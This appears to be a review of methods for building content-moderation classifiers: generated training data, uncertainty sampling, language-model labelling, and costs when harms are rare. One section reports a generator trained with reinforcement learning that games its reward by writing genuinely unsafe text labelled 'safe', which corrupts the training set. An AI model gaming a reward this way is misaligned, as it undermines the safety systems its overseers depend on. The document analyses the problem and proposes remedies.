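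The benefit of clustered selection is also uneven. It didn't help the uncased BERT once the variations were included, and RoBERTa's gain of 4.4 points could come from a single class. Each class counts for a sixth of the score, so an improvement of about 26 points on emergencies alone would produce that gain, and only 82 of the 2,700 test posts were emergencies.

Inherited labels are also risky. In one published example, the annotator labelled a question about where to get nerve agent antidote pens as an emergency. GPT-3.5 turned it into a question about getting an EpiPen for severe allergies, which kept the emergency label even though medical advice would fit better. Having the labeller judge the variations too would catch such changes. A human labeller would have to make 600 judgements instead of 100, but a policy-reading model could make them cheaply.

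### Rewarding a generator for difficult examples

Ilin and colleagues, at Apple, train the generator itself to write text that is hard for the classifier to label correctly. The classifier, or student, is a 300-million-parameter model that checks prompts to chatbots. In the simpler version, they first train the student on three public datasets and calculate its loss on every training example. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the student assigns to the correct label, so it is high when the student is confidently wrong. They discard the 20% of examples with the highest loss, since many of these may have wrong labels, and keep the remaining examples with above-average loss. A 7-billion-parameter generator trains on these hard examples and writes 10,000 new ones, and the student then trains on the new text.

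The more ambitious version adds reinforcement learning, in which the generator earns a reward for each text it writes. The reward is the student's loss, measured against the label that the prompt asked for. The algorithm compares it with the other rewards in the same batch:

adjusted reward = (reward − batch average) / batch standard deviation

The generator becomes more likely to produce texts that earned above-average rewards, and a penalty keeps it from changing too much at once. The student then trains on another 10,000 generated examples, and the process can repeat.

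The table gives the results on ToxicChat's real user prompts.

| Training | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus text from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Plus text from the generator trained with rewards | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After a second round with rewards | 0.470 | 0.694 |

The fine-tuned generator improved the ranking of prompts but made the yes/no decisions worse. The generated examples may have shifted the student's scores so that its old cut-off no longer worked. If so, choosing a new cut-off on real prompts could recover some of the lost F1. On three other benchmarks, F1 rose by 2 to 3.5 points. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from targeting hard examples, because it didn't include a comparison with 10,000 examples from an ordinary generator.

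Reinforcement learning brought no further improvement, and a second round made the results considerably worse. When Ilin and colleagues read the generated texts, they found that the generator was writing unsafe text when asked for safe text, and vice versa. The generator's reward rises with the student's loss. When the generator is asked for a safe example, the loss is 2.3 if the student rates the output 90% likely to be a violation, compared with 0.1 if it rates the output 10% likely. The generator can get the higher reward with a harmless text that looks dangerous, which would be a useful example, or with a real violation, which then enters the training set labelled "safe". One published "safe" example is a request for a way to manipulate people into believing that something is happening.

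This is a label error that the training process encourages. A natural remedy would be to give the reward only when an independent labeller agrees that the text matches the requested label. A policy-reading model could serve as the labeller, but the generator might then learn to exploit the labeller's mistakes, so people would still need to audit the texts that earn the highest rewards.

Ilin and colleagues also found that filtering generated examples helped more than adding more of them. In a separate experiment, adding 100,000 generated examples raised AUPRC on ToxicChat from 0.442 to 0.666, but adding a million raised it only to 0.565. Keeping only generated texts that resembled real validation examples raised it to 0.79. They do not say whether those validation examples were separate from the test set, and if they weren't, that score is inflated. The filter also makes it harder to find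 new harms, because it removes text unlike anything already collected.

### Results on human-written posts

The evidence on whether generated text can replace real text is mixed. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026), a study of cyberbullying dialogues, reports mixed results in earlier work. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) found that a small amount of human-written data plus generated comments performed nearly as well as a full human-written training set, but the task was recognising emotions, not moderation.

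*PersonaHate* offers a more relevant test, though it uses public benchmarks rather than live traffic. Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3, a model with 184 million parameters, on 67,452 generated texts, half of them hate. The table compares the trained model's F1 with the scores of Cardiff-RoBERTa, a small classifier trained on 13 existing hate speech datasets, and a prompted GPT-4o-mini.

| Test set | Source of the text | DeBERTa-v3, generated data | Cardiff-RoBERTa | GPT-4o-mini |
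|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBenchSet | Language models | 88.9 | 82.7 | 89.2 |
| HateXplain | Twitter and Gab | 71.3 | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| Davidson | Twitter | 78.8 | 90.8 | 80.4 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | YouTube, Twitter and Reddit | 70.9 | 68.8 | 70.1 |

DeBERTa-v3 does 10 to 18 points worse on human-written posts than on generated ones. GPT-4o-mini also does worse on human-written posts, so the training data can't account for the whole drop. A student trained only on generated text does about as well as one trained on existing datasets, except on Davidson, where Cardiff-RoBERTa may have benefited from training on similar or overlapping data.

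Live traffic would be harder to classify than these benchmarks, because Zhang and colleagues removed posts labelled offensive but not hateful from the benchmarks that had such a label, and those are the posts a hate speech classifier is most likely to get wrong. They also used HateXplain to choose the four-vote rule for labelling, so the HateXplain test is not fully independent of the training data.

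### Harms that nobody asks for

The main objection to generation is that it produces only harms the prompt writer already thought of. A pipeline may generate a million examples and still have none of a scam missing from its list. *HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges that its coverage depends on how finely its policy divides harms, and even its 2,416 harmful subcategories can't include a harm its writers didn't foresee.

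A generator may also leave out harms even when the prompter names them. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes evidence that each model's safety constraints shape the abuse it generates, including which kinds it tends not to write. In *PersonaHate*, Llama 3.1 8B produced usable text for 99.2% of prompts and Claude 3 Haiku for only 12.3%. If generators refuse most often for the worst harms, the student will have the fewest examples of the content on which its mistakes matter most.

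Naming a harm is much easier than finding hundreds of examples of it. A moderator who reads about a new kind of abuse in the news can generate training examples the same day. To test this, Zhang and colleagues generated and labelled 540 examples across six topics that older datasets might miss, including hate related to masks, vaccines and the Capitol riot. Fine-tuning on these examples raised overall F1 from 61.0 to 76.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 61.1 to 72.7 for Cardiff-RoBERTa.

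The Cardiff-RoBERTa result is more convincing. Llama had no previous fine-tuning for hate speech, so almost any relevant examples might have helped it. Cardiff-RoBERTa was already a hate speech classifier, and training on the general *PersonaHate* set had raised its average on the four older benchmarks by only 0.5 points. Its gain on the new topics was much larger, which suggests that examples of those topics caused it.

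But the researchers took the topics from the benchmark, so they knew what the test would cover. The experiment shows that a classifier can catch up quickly once someone has named a harm, which is valuable when policies or events change. It doesn't answer the objection for harms that nobody has named yet. A harder test would be to generate examples for five of the topics and measure the classifier on the sixth.

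## The Federal Reserve study: spending language-model calls on uncertain items

Generated text helps with harms that the pool lacks, but for harms the pool contains, the operator still has to decide which items justify a call to the large model. Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) at the US Federal Reserve Board tested a form of uncertainty sampling for this purpose in *LLM on a Budget*. They used public comments on Fed announcements and rules, and financial news headlines, rather than moderation traffic.

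The labeller is Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters. It sorts the comments by type of sender, and the headlines by whether they point to rising, falling or flat GDP. The team ran Gemma on its own hardware, so it reports how many labels it saved, and readers have to infer any saving in money.

### Selecting items by lottery

The method is called multi-class randomized accept/reject uncertainty sampling. It draws an item at random from the pool, has the student score it, and sends it to the labeller with probability

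chance of acceptance = 1 − P(y₁ | x)

where P(y₁ | x) is again the probability of the most probable class. This is the least-confidence measure, used as a probability instead of a ranking. If the method rejects the item, it draws another. Once it has accepted 25 items, Gemma labels them, the student retrains, and the process repeats until the budget is spent. (The paper's pseudocode shows a single pass through the pool with training at the end, but the experiments work in batches.)

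Here are three invented headlines with the student's probabilities.

| Headline | Rising | Falling | Flat | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

From a pool with 1,000 headlines of each kind, one pass would send Gemma about 600 like A, 300 like B and 20 like C. If a ranking by uncertainty selected the same total of 920, it would take only headlines like A. Gemma's labels for the 20 headlines like C may correct some of the student's confident mistakes. The lottery also spreads the labels out, whereas a ranking can repeatedly select headlines from one noisy region of the boundary.

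The method also saves the student from scoring the whole pool in every round. One student, with an acceptance rate of 18.2%, needs to score about 137 comments to fill a batch of 25. Ranking would require scoring all 125,179 comments, about 912 times as many. In general, the saving factor is the pool size times the acceptance rate, divided by the batch size. It fell to 10 for a student so overconfident that the method accepted only 0.2% of the comments.

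These factors cover only the student's scoring work, which was already fast. DistilBERT, the slowest student, scored 32 comments in 2.8 milliseconds, so it could score the entire pool in about 11 seconds. At that speed, a billion items would take about a day per round, and the lottery would be worth using. A service that already runs its student on all traffic would gain little from this part of the method.

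### Five students against random sampling

Luccioli and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a small language model, and four older, lighter methods that classify embeddings: a support vector machine, linear discriminant analysis, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. They compared their selection method only with random sampling. The budget was 6,275 labels for the comments and 6,150 for the headlines, about half of the 12,288 headlines in the pool. Some targets in the table use balanced accuracy, which averages the recall for each class and so gives a rare class as much weight as a common one.

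| Student | Texts and target | Labels, lottery | Labels, random | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Comments, 80% balanced accuracy | 1,200 | over 6,275 | at least 81% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Comments, 90% accuracy | 1,825 | over 6,275 | at least 71% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Comments, 90% accuracy | 2,250 | over 6,275 | at least 64% |
| Random forest | Headlines, 75% accuracy | 2,200 | over 6,150 | at least 64% |
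| Support vector machine | Comments, 90% accuracy | 875 | 2,075 | 58% |
| DistilBERT | Typical result | not given | not given | 10–20% |
| Random forest | Comments, accuracy | not given | not given | little or none |

The "up to 80%" in the paper's abstract corresponds to the top row. In four of the rows, random sampling never reached the target, so the true reduction could be larger. But the team reports only targets that the lottery reached within its budget, so the results wouldn't show it if random sampling did better at some higher target.

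DistilBERT's result matters most for moderation, because the student classifiers at OpenAI and in ShieldGemma are also language models. It is the weakest of the five results, except that the random forest's is weaker on plain accuracy. It also comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five runs. Luccioli and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT already learns well from random examples and that its confidence scores are poorly calibrated. When labels are cheap, saving 10% to 20% of them may not justify a selection system. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tests labelling the whole pool instead, using TikTok comments.

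The experiment also doesn't compare the lottery's accuracy with that of ordinary uncertainty sampling. Luccioli and colleagues rely instead on earlier work, partly by one of them, which found that the two methods had comparable accuracy on yes/no tasks.

### At a prevalence of 0.1%

Luccioli and colleagues don't report how common each class was. The random forest gained a lot in balanced accuracy and almost nothing in plain accuracy, which suggests that some types of commenter were scarce. But they can't have been very scarce, because each run began by labelling random items until every class had appeared, and the support vector machine reached 90% accuracy after 875 labels. If that count includes the starting set, the rarest class was probably more common than 1 in 875. If a harm occurred once in 10,000 items, finding the first example this way would take 10,000 labels on average, more than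 the whole budget.

The lottery has another weakness when violations are rare. Suppose a pool of 1,000,000 items contains 1,000 violations, and the budget is 1,000 labels. The student gives 1,200 items a score of 0.5, and 600 of these are violations. All other items, including the remaining 400 violations, get the same low score. The table shows how many violations each method finds.

| Score of the other 998,800 items | Found by lottery | Found by ranking |
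|---|---|---|
| 0.0004, their true rate of violations | about 300 | about 500 |
| 0.01 | about 29 | about 500 |

In the first row, the lottery accepts half of the 1,200 doubtful items and about 400 of the rest. In the second row, each low-scoring item has only a 1% chance of being accepted, but there are so many that they take 94% of the places. An error of one percentage point in the lowest scores, which few operators would notice, therefore loses nine-tenths of the violations. The error doesn't affect ranking because the items stay in the same order. An operator could avoid the problem by limiting the lottery to items above a minimum score and labeling a separate random sample.

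Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) provide better evidence that uncertainty sampling itself can work on very rare classes. In *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, they looked for duplicates among all possible pairs of questions from an online forum, where about 1 pair in 190,000 is a duplicate. A classifier trained on the usual, roughly balanced dataset had an average precision (a measure much like AUPRC) of 2.4%. Uncertainty sampling raised it to 32.5%. In a second task, with 1 positive in 57,000, average precision rose from 2.4% to 20.1%. The labels came from existing datasets, not a language model, and the baseline classifiers were trained on those datasets' own training examples instead of a random sample.

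Mussmann and colleagues searched the whole pool for uncertain pairs. They note that a small random subset is enough when the classes are balanced, but when only 1 pair in 190,000 is a duplicate, a subset of 1,000 pairs would almost never contain one. They made the full search practical by using embeddings to look up uncertain pairs, a technique that requires the items to be pairs. For single images, the neighbour search proposed in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* gave results similar to a full search and reduced the computation needed for selection by up to a factor of 1,000.

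The benefit is less consistent when the imbalance is milder. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two imbalanced versions of a question-sorting dataset, with the existing labels standing in for a human labeller. With 10% of the pool labelled, least-confidence sampling raised balanced accuracy from 83.4% to 91.4% on one version and from 87.3% to 89.6% on the other. With 20% labelled, it no longer had an advantage on the second version. The original dataset has only about 5,000 training questions, too few to simulate a harm with a prevalence of 0.1%.

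### Wrong labels on uncertain items

Uncertainty sampling works only if the labeller can correctly label the items that the student is uncertain about. Suppose a policy-reading model mislabels 2% of easy items and 25% of hard ones, and 5% of traffic is hard. About 3% of the labels in a random batch would then be wrong, compared with about 20% in a batch where uncertainty sampling has raised the share of hard items to 80%.

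The *PersonaHate* results described earlier fit this pattern, since the panel of models did much worse on texts that divided the human annotators. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) examined 442 disputed verdicts by language models and judged 46% of them to be borderline cases. This doesn't prove that errors concentrate in borderline cases, because the study doesn't report what share of the items the models got right were also borderline. When its researchers relabelled the disputed items, they disagreed with the original human label in 44% of the borderline cases, compared with 2.5% of the others. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore have been reasonable answers.

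A better labeller may not help with such items. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tried three ways of training on the human labels in HateXplain, including one that kept each annotator's view separate. None recovered accuracy on posts at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. In 73% of pairs of annotators who disagreed on the label, both had highlighted largely the same words, so they apparently saw the same evidence but set the threshold differently. A policy that defined the threshold more precisely would probably help more than another labeller's opinion.

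Language models can also err more often in one direction. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini relabelled an existing set of texts and differed from the human labels on 13.6% of them. It labelled 748 texts hateful that people had labelled harmless, and made the opposite change to 270. A bias towards flagging is especially harmful when violations are rare.

Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, simulated how much this harms the student, using three tabular datasets and a simple classifier that started with 20 correct labels and added 100 more. He flipped up to 30% of the labels in the pool, either at random or more often for items that were difficult for a separate model. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.1 to 1.8 points of balanced accuracy, averaged over the run. On one dataset, concentrating the errors on difficult items reduced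 that advantage by about a point more than random errors did. It had no clear effect on the other two. Averaged over the run, uncertainty sampling never did worse than random sampling.

Uy also compared runs with about the same number of wrong labels and found no sign that errors on difficult items did extra damage. Any harm seems to come from collecting more errors. If so, operators could reduce it by having a second labeller check the most uncertain items.

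But the simulation is easier than moderation because it kept every item's chance of a wrong label below 45%, so the labeller was always more likely to be right than wrong. That isn't true of a policy-reading model that has misread a clause, and asking it again would return the same mistake. Positives were also common, making up 37% to 65% of each dataset.

When the labels contained no errors, uncertainty sampling on the largest dataset raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points, but it lowered the share of positives caught by 3.2 points at a false-alarm rate of 1% and by 9.2 points at a rate of 10%. Moderation classifiers usually have to operate at low false-alarm rates, so a team that measured only balanced accuracy could adopt the worse method.

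The Federal Reserve study can't show how many of Gemma's labels were wrong. Luccioli and colleagues report no human-checked labels and describe the goal as a student model that mimics the large model, so accuracy apparently means agreement with Gemma, in which case a student that copied Gemma's mistakes would be marked correct.

### Labelling with several models

As with ShieldGemma's human raters, a majority vote removes fewer errors when the labellers make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to share mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

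*Next Generation Active Learning* replaces the vote with a trained combiner. Five language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, label an item several times. The combiner, a set of boosted decision trees, receives the probability each model gives to each class and how often the model chose it. It learns which models to rely on from 50 items with true labels, then adds to its training data the unlabelled items on which it is at least 90% confident. The table shows the share of labels that were correct.

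| Task | Best single model | Majority vote | Trained combiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 83.5% | 82.5% | 88.9% |
| Film reviews | 95.0% | 94.2% | 95.4% |
| Question types | 76.8% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| Medical abstracts | 73.1% | 68.0% | 77.7% |

Voting did worse than the best single model on every task, though an operator wouldn't know in advance which model was best. The combiner beat that model by 0.4 to 5.4 points. But the team also validated the combiner on a further 452 to 29,672 labelled items, depending on the task, so it had more than 50 true labels to work with. For a harm at 0.1% prevalence, 50 random items would contain no violations about 95% of the time, leaving the combiner no examples of the harm to learn from.

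To detect unreliable labels, the system compares the combiner's label with the student's prediction from the previous round, before the student trained on the item. If they differ, the label gets half weight in training. The system also trains the student to rule out any class to which all five models give a probability below 0.001. Both steps improved the student, the second more than the first. With both, it performed about as well as a student trained on the true labels. For a yes/no policy, however, ruling out "harmless" is the same as labelling the item a violation, so the second step only gives extra weight to labels to which all the models give a probability near 1.

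The disagreement check is least informative on the items that uncertainty sampling selects. Suppose the labeller is wrong on 20% of yes/no items, and the student's mistakes are independent of the labeller's. If the student is right 90% of the time, a disagreement means a 69% chance that the label is wrong. If the student is right half the time, as it would be on items scored 0.5, the chance is still 20%, the same as without the check. The published test doesn't settle how well the check works, because it measures the share of all labels that are correct and also pass the check, so a check that passed every label would get the highest possible score.

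Halving the weight could harm a moderation classifier. A student that was never trained on a new kind of threat will predict "harmless", so every correct label for that threat counts as a disagreement and loses half its influence. Sending disagreements to a person would be safer, and there may be few enough to make this practical. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three large models given the same written policy disagreed on about 84 in 1,000 conversations for non-violent crime and 14 in 1,000 for hate speech. For three people, the figures were 301 and 23. The rates would be higher in a batch chosen for uncertainty. The reviewer would also need to see some items on which the models agree, to catch shared misreadings of the policy.

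## A 2026 test on TikTok comments: is selection still needed when labels are cheap?

The strongest argument against active learning is that its main benefit is saving labels, which are now very cheap. An operator who can afford to have a policy-reading model label the whole pool doesn't need a selection rule, repeated retraining or a starting set of violations. The resulting training set has the same mix of content as the pool and doesn't depend on a particular student model's selections.

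*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work on language processing and found that they expect active learning, which selects the examples to label, to stay relevant and to benefit from large language models. The survey measured opinion, whereas *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (April 2026) used German TikTok comments to test whether selection is still needed when labels are cheap.

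### Four selection methods and a random baseline

The researchers collected comments posted under the videos of six German political parties. After they removed duplicates, emoji-only comments and comments in other languages, 277,902 remained. The task was to find hostility towards immigrants as a group, not criticism of immigration policy. Llama 3.3, a cheaper language model, first filtered for comments that discussed immigration. It kept 25,974, or 9.3%, at an estimated cost of about $6.

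Two larger models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, then labelled all the remaining comments. For each comment, they answered whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. If a model answered yes to both, its label for the comment was "violation". GPT-5.2 flagged 21.8% of the comments and Qwen3.5 flagged 30.6%.

Six crowd workers answered the same questions for 5,000 of the comments. Of these, 3,800 were labeled by one worker each and used for training. The other 1,200 were labeled by three to six workers each, and the majority label was used to validate and test every student classifier, including those trained on the models' labels.

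The selection experiments took place inside the set of 3,800. Each run began with 30 comments, balanced between violations and harmless comments, and added 50 more in each of ten rounds. The researchers compared random choice with four methods:

- Entropy, the uncertainty measure described earlier, picks the comments scored nearest 0.5.
- BALD runs the student ten times with random parts of the network switched off and picks the comments on which the runs disagree.
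- Core-Set picks the comments farthest from those already chosen.
- BADGE looks for comments that are both uncertain and different from one another.

The students were four small language models with 110 to 278 million parameters. Each ran with ten random seeds and with labels from each of three sources (people, GPT-5.2 and Qwen). Four models and three label sources give 12 comparisons per method, and the table shows in how many of them the method beat random choice on macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for violations and the F1 for harmless comments, taken here over the whole run.

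| Method | Better than random | Equal | Worse | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 8 | 2 | 2 | +0.9 points |
| BADGE | 7 | 1 | 4 | +0.1 points |
| BALD | 3 | 1 | 8 | −1.1 points |
| Core-Set | 0 | 0 | 12 | −2.2 points |

No method reliably beat random choice. Entropy did slightly better in most comparisons and worse in two, both with the multilingual XLM-R as the student. With human labels, entropy's final lead ranged from 0.2 to 2.6 points, depending on the student. Core-Set, which doesn't use the student's predictions, did worse than random choice every time.

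The wording of the labelling prompt mattered more than the selection method. When GPT-5.2 answered a single broad question, it flagged 30.2% of the pool and agreed with the human verdict on 77.3% of the evaluation comments, compared with 84.4% agreement when it answered two narrow questions. Student models trained on 3,800 of its labels scored roughly 2 to 5 points higher when the labels came from the two-question prompt. On a pool like this one, an operator with a week available would probably gain more by improving the prompt than by tuning a selector.

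### Labelling the whole pool

GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28, or about $0.001 each. Setting aside the 1,200 evaluation comments left 24,774 for training. The table shows macro-F1 on the test comments.

| Training labels | Cost | German BERT | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human, chosen by entropy | $44 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
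| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | about $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

The full set of GPT-5.2 labels beat the human labels on three of the four student models and cost less than a tenth as much. It also beat the 530 human labels chosen by active learning on all four models, and cost less.

German BERT is the exception, possibly because of a single failed run. Its scores varied much more between runs with the full set of GPT-5.2 labels than with Qwen's labels (a standard deviation of 0.053 against 0.018). A student that marked every comment harmless would score about 0.44, and one such run in ten would lower the average by about 0.03. If that happened, German BERT would have averaged close to 0.75 without the failed run, and the full set would have scored highest on all four models.

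The human labels were also a weak baseline. Each training label came from a single crowd worker, and the workers' thresholds differed widely. In the main round, one flagged 37% of comments and another 16%. *Next Generation Active Learning*, the multi-model method described in the previous section, starts from the opposite concern, that language models' labels often fall short in real use. In this test, GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful per comment as one crowd worker's, except for training ModernGBERT, which did better with GPT-5.2's. Labels from trained experts might have been a stronger baseline.

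### The filter had already done the selecting

The result is weaker evidence about rare harms, because Llama's filter was itself a very effective selector. GPT-5.2 found 5,651 violations in the filtered pool, or 21.8% of the comments there. If the filter removed no violations, they made up about 2% of the original comments, so filtering raised their share nearly elevenfold. That is close to the twelvefold gain OpenAI's whole strategy achieved for violations of any kind.

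The 3,800 comments used for the selection experiments had an even higher share of violations, about 23% according to the human labels, because the researchers had sampled extra violations for the crowd workers. A random batch of 50 would therefore contain about 12 violations, and even a perfect selector could raise the share only about fourfold. The balanced starting set also removed the cold start problem, which is often the hardest part for a rare harm.

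The researchers acknowledge this limit and warn that the results may differ on an unfiltered corpus. They also conclude that improving the pool helps more reliably than improving the selection rule. That conclusion fits their data, but building the pool is itself an earlier selection step. The filter worked because immigration is a topic that a cheap model can recognise. A policy on threats or scams has no such topic to filter on, since people can threaten each other about anything.

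OpenAI's gains came from unfiltered traffic, in which threatening hate made up 0.03% of a random sample. The two results don't conflict, because random sampling finds plenty of violations when they make up a fifth of the items, and a selector can then only improve which violations get labeled. If only one item in 3,000 is a violation, the selector's main job is to find any.

### What labelling everything costs at 0.03%

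The number of random labels needed to collect a given number of violations is

labels = violations wanted / prevalence

Finding 1,000 violations would take about 4,600 labels in the filtered TikTok pool and about 49,000 in the unfiltered comments. At GPT-5.2's price, those labels would cost $5 and $53. If only 0.03% of comments were violations, it would take about 3.3 million labels and cost about $3,600.

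A large platform can easily pay $3,600, so cost alone doesn't rule out labelling everything, even for a fairly rare harm. But the TikTok task was unusually cheap. GPT-5.2 read only about 310 tokens per comment, including the instructions, and wrote about 80. Its price also included OpenAI's 50% discount for work that can take up to 24 hours.

A real content policy may run to thousands of tokens. If a token written costs eight times as much as a token read, the $28 bill implies a price of about $1.12 per million tokens read. At that price, a policy 5,000 tokens longer would add about half a cent to the cost of every label.

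Reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its verdict, also raises the price. The researchers ran Qwen both ways on local hardware and estimated that renting the same computing power would cost $73 with reasoning and $7 without. Students trained on the full set of labels scored within 0.8 points of each other whether or not Qwen had used reasoning to produce the labels, so reasoning was poor value here, although it might help more with a complicated policy.

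The next table gives the cost of labelling 3.3 million random items. The rows with several policies assume that each harm has a prevalence of 0.03% and that the model checks an item against each policy in a separate call.

| Labelling method | Cost per item | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen without reasoning | $0.0003 | $900 |
| GPT-5.2, as in the TikTok study | $0.0011 | $3,600 |
| Qwen with reasoning | $0.0028 | $9,400 |
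| GPT-5.2, policy 5,000 tokens longer | $0.0067 | $22,000 |
| GPT-5.2, ten short policies | $0.011 | $36,000 |
| GPT-5.2, ten long policies | $0.067 | $220,000 |

Discounts for text repeated across calls would lower the costs in the rows with long policies, but the operator may have to pay for labeling again whenever a policy changes.

With an enrichment of 22, as OpenAI reported for threatening hate, selection would cut the GPT-5.2 bill for one short policy from $3,600 to about $160. At OpenAI's rate of about 13 finds per 500,000 items, this would require searching some 37 million items, which would add about $370 at the invented scoring price used earlier. The net saving of roughly $3,000 might not cover an engineer's time. For ten long policies, the bill would fall from $220,000 to about $10,000, and that saving clearly would cover it. For a harm found once in 100,000 items, every total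 in the table would be 30 times larger.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle than price. If 0.03% of items are violations, a labeller that wrongly flags more than about 3 in 10,000 harmless items will put more false violations than real ones in the training set. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 flagged about 15% of the comments that crowd workers had judged harmless. Those comments were mostly about immigration and therefore hard to judge, and the error rate on recipes and football would be far lower. Some of GPT-5.2's flags may also have been defensible. Still, 15% is so far above 0.03% that an operator should measure the false-alarm rate on random traffic before labelling millions of items.

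### Confident mistakes

Students trained on the large models' labels were more confident when they were wrong. A yes/no student's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, so an error made with over 90% confidence is either a harmless comment scored above 0.9 or a violation scored below 0.1. The table shows what share of each student's errors were made with over 90% confidence.

| Student | 3,800 human labels | Full pool, GPT-5.2 | Full pool, Qwen |
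|---|---|---|---|
| German BERT | 7.7% | 19.6% | 29.4% |
| ModernGBERT | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| gbert-base | 8.9% | 11.3% | 38.6% |
| XLM-R | 2.2% | 18.3% | 21.0% |

The students trained on model labels also had more than six times as many labels. Training on more data can itself make neural networks more confident, so the table doesn't prove that the source of the labels is the cause. Qwen's reasoning wasn't the main cause, since the share was still 16% to 35% with reasoning switched off.

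The source of the labels could plausibly contribute, because a model applies the same reading of a policy every time, whereas six people with different thresholds contradict one another. For example, GPT-5.2 flagged 82% of the comments about border control, while the crowd workers flagged 33%. Most of those comments attacked politicians or their decisions, not immigrants. A student model trained on thousands of such comments with the same label gets no conflicting labels that would make it less confident.

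If a service sends only its doubtful cases to human reviewers, they never see the classifier's confident mistakes, according to the study. The same reasoning applies to the next round of uncertainty sampling, though the study didn't test it. Suppose the student makes 200 errors on the unlabelled pool. With the shares in the table, between 4 and 28 of them would be confident errors after training on human labels, and between 42 and 77 after training on Qwen's. A selector that ranks items by their distance from 0.5 would reach these errors only after selecting every item scored between 0.1 and 0.9. In a large pool it would never get that far, so the student would retrain without the corrections it most needs. The Federal Reserve's lottery would accept each of these confident errors with a probability below 10%.

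Higher confidence alone wouldn't cause this, because a ranking depends only on the order of the items. The harm comes when the student's confidence in its errors rises above its confidence in many of its correct verdicts. The figures above describe only the errors, so they don't show how far this happened.

The selection experiments provide only weak evidence. Entropy selection's average lead over random choice was 1.1 points with human labels and 0.7 points with either model's labels. The difference is small, and the student models in those experiments were trained on at most 530 labels, too few to show the effect of training on a whole pool.

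Even if the selector picked an item that the student had confidently misclassified, the labeller would repeat the error if the student had learned it from the labeller. An independent expert who relabelled 120 of the TikTok evaluation comments disagreed with Qwen on 29 of them, and in 26 of those cases Qwen had flagged a comment that the expert considered harmless. A person would therefore have to check some confidently scored items. Checking items scored above 0.9 would reveal the false alarms with little effort. Violations scored below 0.1 are much harder to find because nearly all harmless traffic also scores that low.

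### Earlier failures to beat random choice

Active learning had a mixed record before language models were used to label data. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) tested three selection methods with three kinds of classifier on four text classification datasets. It averaged ten runs for each result and compared accuracy after labelling 10% and 20% of the pool. Active learning beat random sampling in 60.9% of cases. At least one method beat random sampling for 75% of the combinations of classifier, dataset and training set size, but it was not always the same one.

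An operator has to choose the active learning method in advance. Lowell and colleagues found that a method's early lead didn't guarantee a later one, and that details such as the choice of pretrained word embeddings could change the results considerably. Checking the choice of method would require a large random sample, which would use up the labels that active learning was meant to save. Cheap model labels weaken this objection, since an operator can now buy a random comparison set for a few dollars, at least for a common harm.

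Their other finding matters more for a service that replaces its student every year or so. Training one classifier on data chosen by another beat random sampling in only 37.5% of cases. On film reviews, for example, a neural network reached 67.2% accuracy with random data and 65.1% with data chosen by a support vector machine. This happens because the selected items reflect the weaknesses of the classifier that chose them, and its successor has different ones. ShieldGemma was exposed to this risk because Gemma 1 was used to choose the training data for Gemma 2. If a policy-reading model supplies the labels, the operator can reduce the problem by using each new student to choose a new batch.

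Neither finding is a test of rare harms. Two of the four datasets were split exactly in half, and in the third the smaller class made up 36%. Only the fourth, which sorts questions into six types, had a rare class (95 of 5,952 examples). Active learning did consistently poorly on that dataset, but a class that makes up 1.6% of the data hardly affects overall accuracy, so even a large improvement on that class wouldn't have shown.

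In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found a more general failure in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. They tried eight selection methods with five models on four datasets, and none consistently beat random choice. They ruled out several familiar explanations. Larger starting sets didn't solve the problem, so the cause wasn't just a cold start. Core-Set, which avoids near-duplicates, also failed, as did methods designed to estimate uncertainty better.

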